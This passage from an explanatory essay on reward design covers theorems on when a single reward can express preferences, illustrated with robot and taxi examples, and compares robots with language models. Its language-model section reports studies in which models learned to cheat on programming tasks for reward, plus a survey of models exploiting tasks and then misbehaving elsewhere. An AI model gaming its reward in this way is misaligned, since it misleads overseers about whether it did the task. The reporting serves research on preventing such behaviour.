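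In a single known building, the designer can work around this problem. Suppose a wheeled robot can roll down a step into a garden but can't climb back. The designer identifies every place the robot can't return from and penalises entering it. In the next building, a ramp leads to the garden, and the same penalty keeps the robot out for no reason. If the kitchen there is down a step, the reward doesn't penalise entering it, even though the robot can't get back out. Skalse and Abate prove that for any instruction of this kind, some reward ranks policies correctly in a given environment, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the instruction didn't really depend on what is possible. They argue that the workaround defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to cope with environments that nobody has mapped.

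Much of the research on side effects is about how to express such instructions, and a robot can follow them if its designers use something other than an ordinary reward. For example, they can write a program that estimates during training whether the robot can still get back, and use that estimate in the reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore can't express strict priorities, limits, or the aim of making the worst score as good as possible. Attitudes to risk are another problem. Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. With a discount rate of at least 0.5, no new step reward can turn the original return into one that reflects this kind of caution in every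 environment.

These proofs require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the designer only needs one policy to come out best, some reward will achieve that, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate prefer to require the full ranking because training on a real robot rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the other side and ask what preferences must be like for a reward to suffice. They prove that five conditions are necessary and sufficient:

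1. The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equal.
2. The comparisons don't go round in circles.
3. Mixing both prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. If one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
5. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount that depends on the step, but changes nothing else.

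Together these conditions allow the value of any course of events to be built up one step at a time:

value of a step and what follows = reward for the step + discount × value of what follows

Bowling and colleagues discuss an automated taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy. If its owner can name a fair exchange rate between the three, a single number can represent them all. An owner who would not accept even a slight increase in danger for any gain in punctuality violates the fourth condition. The rulebooks express this kind of preference by ranking.

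A limit on how often something may happen violates the third condition. Suppose a taxi company wants as many fast rides as possible but allows harsh braking on at most half of all rides. Fast rides always involve harsh braking, and slow rides never do. Plan A makes half the rides fast, and plan B makes all of them fast. The company prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip before each ride decides whether to follow the plan or drive slowly. A quarter of the rides are then fast under A and half under B, which the limit allows, so the company prefers B. With a fixed reward, the return of a mixture is the average of the returns of its parts, so mixing both plans with the same slow driving could never reverse their order.

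Failures of the fifth condition are easier to repair. A passenger might forgive one hard stop but resent a second, so the penalty for braking hard depends on what happened earlier. An ordinary reward can express this if the robot's state includes a count of previous hard stops. No fixed reward can express the taxi company's budget, even with extra memory. The constrained methods described earlier handle budgets by changing the multiplier as they go.

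Most preferences about how a robot acts are less awkward than these. Someone who wants a softer touch and would wait a little longer for it meets all five conditions. A preference for giving way at a stop line may meet them too, but the Tartu researchers have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning this from human driving. The difficulty of recognising the behaviour would remain even if a reward could express every preference.

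### The same problems in language models

Developers of language models also write rewards for manner. A model that learns from people's choices between answers may pick up a liking for length, because people sometimes choose the longer answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a mixture:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

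Suppose the feature is length and α is 0.7. A concise answer with quality 0.9 and length 0.1 scores 0.66, while a padded one with quality 0.7 and length 0.9 scores 0.76, so training favours padding. The paper shows that such training can lower the share of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed to predict people's choices well.

A length penalty can correct this, just as an impact penalty corrects slamming, and its weight must be chosen in a similar way. If the developer subtracts w × length, the concise answer beats the padded one once w exceeds 0.125. If w exceeds 1, the concise answer loses to an even shorter one with a quality of 0.8 and a length near zero. A model trained with such a high weight would be curt, like the robot hand that avoids a penalty by doing less of its job.

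*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained small language models on programming problems where they could earn reward by cheating. The models cheated, then began to solve problems properly, and in some cases went back to cheating. Whether they went back depended on how often they succeeded without cheating. One model kept solving problems properly when the researchers gave it easier ones. The models returned to cheating sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted in each training update. Similarly, when a robot rarely succeeds at its task, training responds mostly to whatever other reward the robot can get.

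Other findings may not carry over to robots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned to exploit harmless practice tasks, then exploited new ones and in some cases behaved badly in unrelated ways. A language model's broad knowledge can connect one kind of cheating with another. The Tartu policy has 638,000 parameters and was trained only to drive, so there is little reason to expect that driving around a painted line would teach it to cheat at anything else. Robots controlled by large general-purpose models might be different.

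Robot designers have an advantage because many of the things they care about are physical quantities, such as force, speed and distance, which sensors can measure whether or not the reward includes them. An international specification for robots that work beside people gives force limits for different parts of the body, so an auditor can reject 3,000 newtons on an arm without knowing anything about the reward. No comparable sensor exists for whether an answer is helpful or honest. Hidden tests do a similar job for computer programs, but someone has to write them.

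The advantage disappears when the auditor doesn't look at the measurements. In the reward-design comparison, a model that judged behaviour from images scored some clips even though the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered this only by inspecting the clips. The researchers recommend giving such judges the relevant numbers, such as speed when the task is about speed.

A robot's mistake during training can break a finger or crash a car, and discarding the trial doesn't undo the damage. A developer can discard a language model's bad answer without harming anyone, though this is less true of models that act on real computer systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of repeated revision assumes that each step between revisions is small, and a collision isn't a small step. Designers can make most of their mistakes in simulation, but the simulator may misrepresent the contact forces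 they are worried about. The first trials on a real arm therefore need a force limit in the controls that works whatever the policy has learned.
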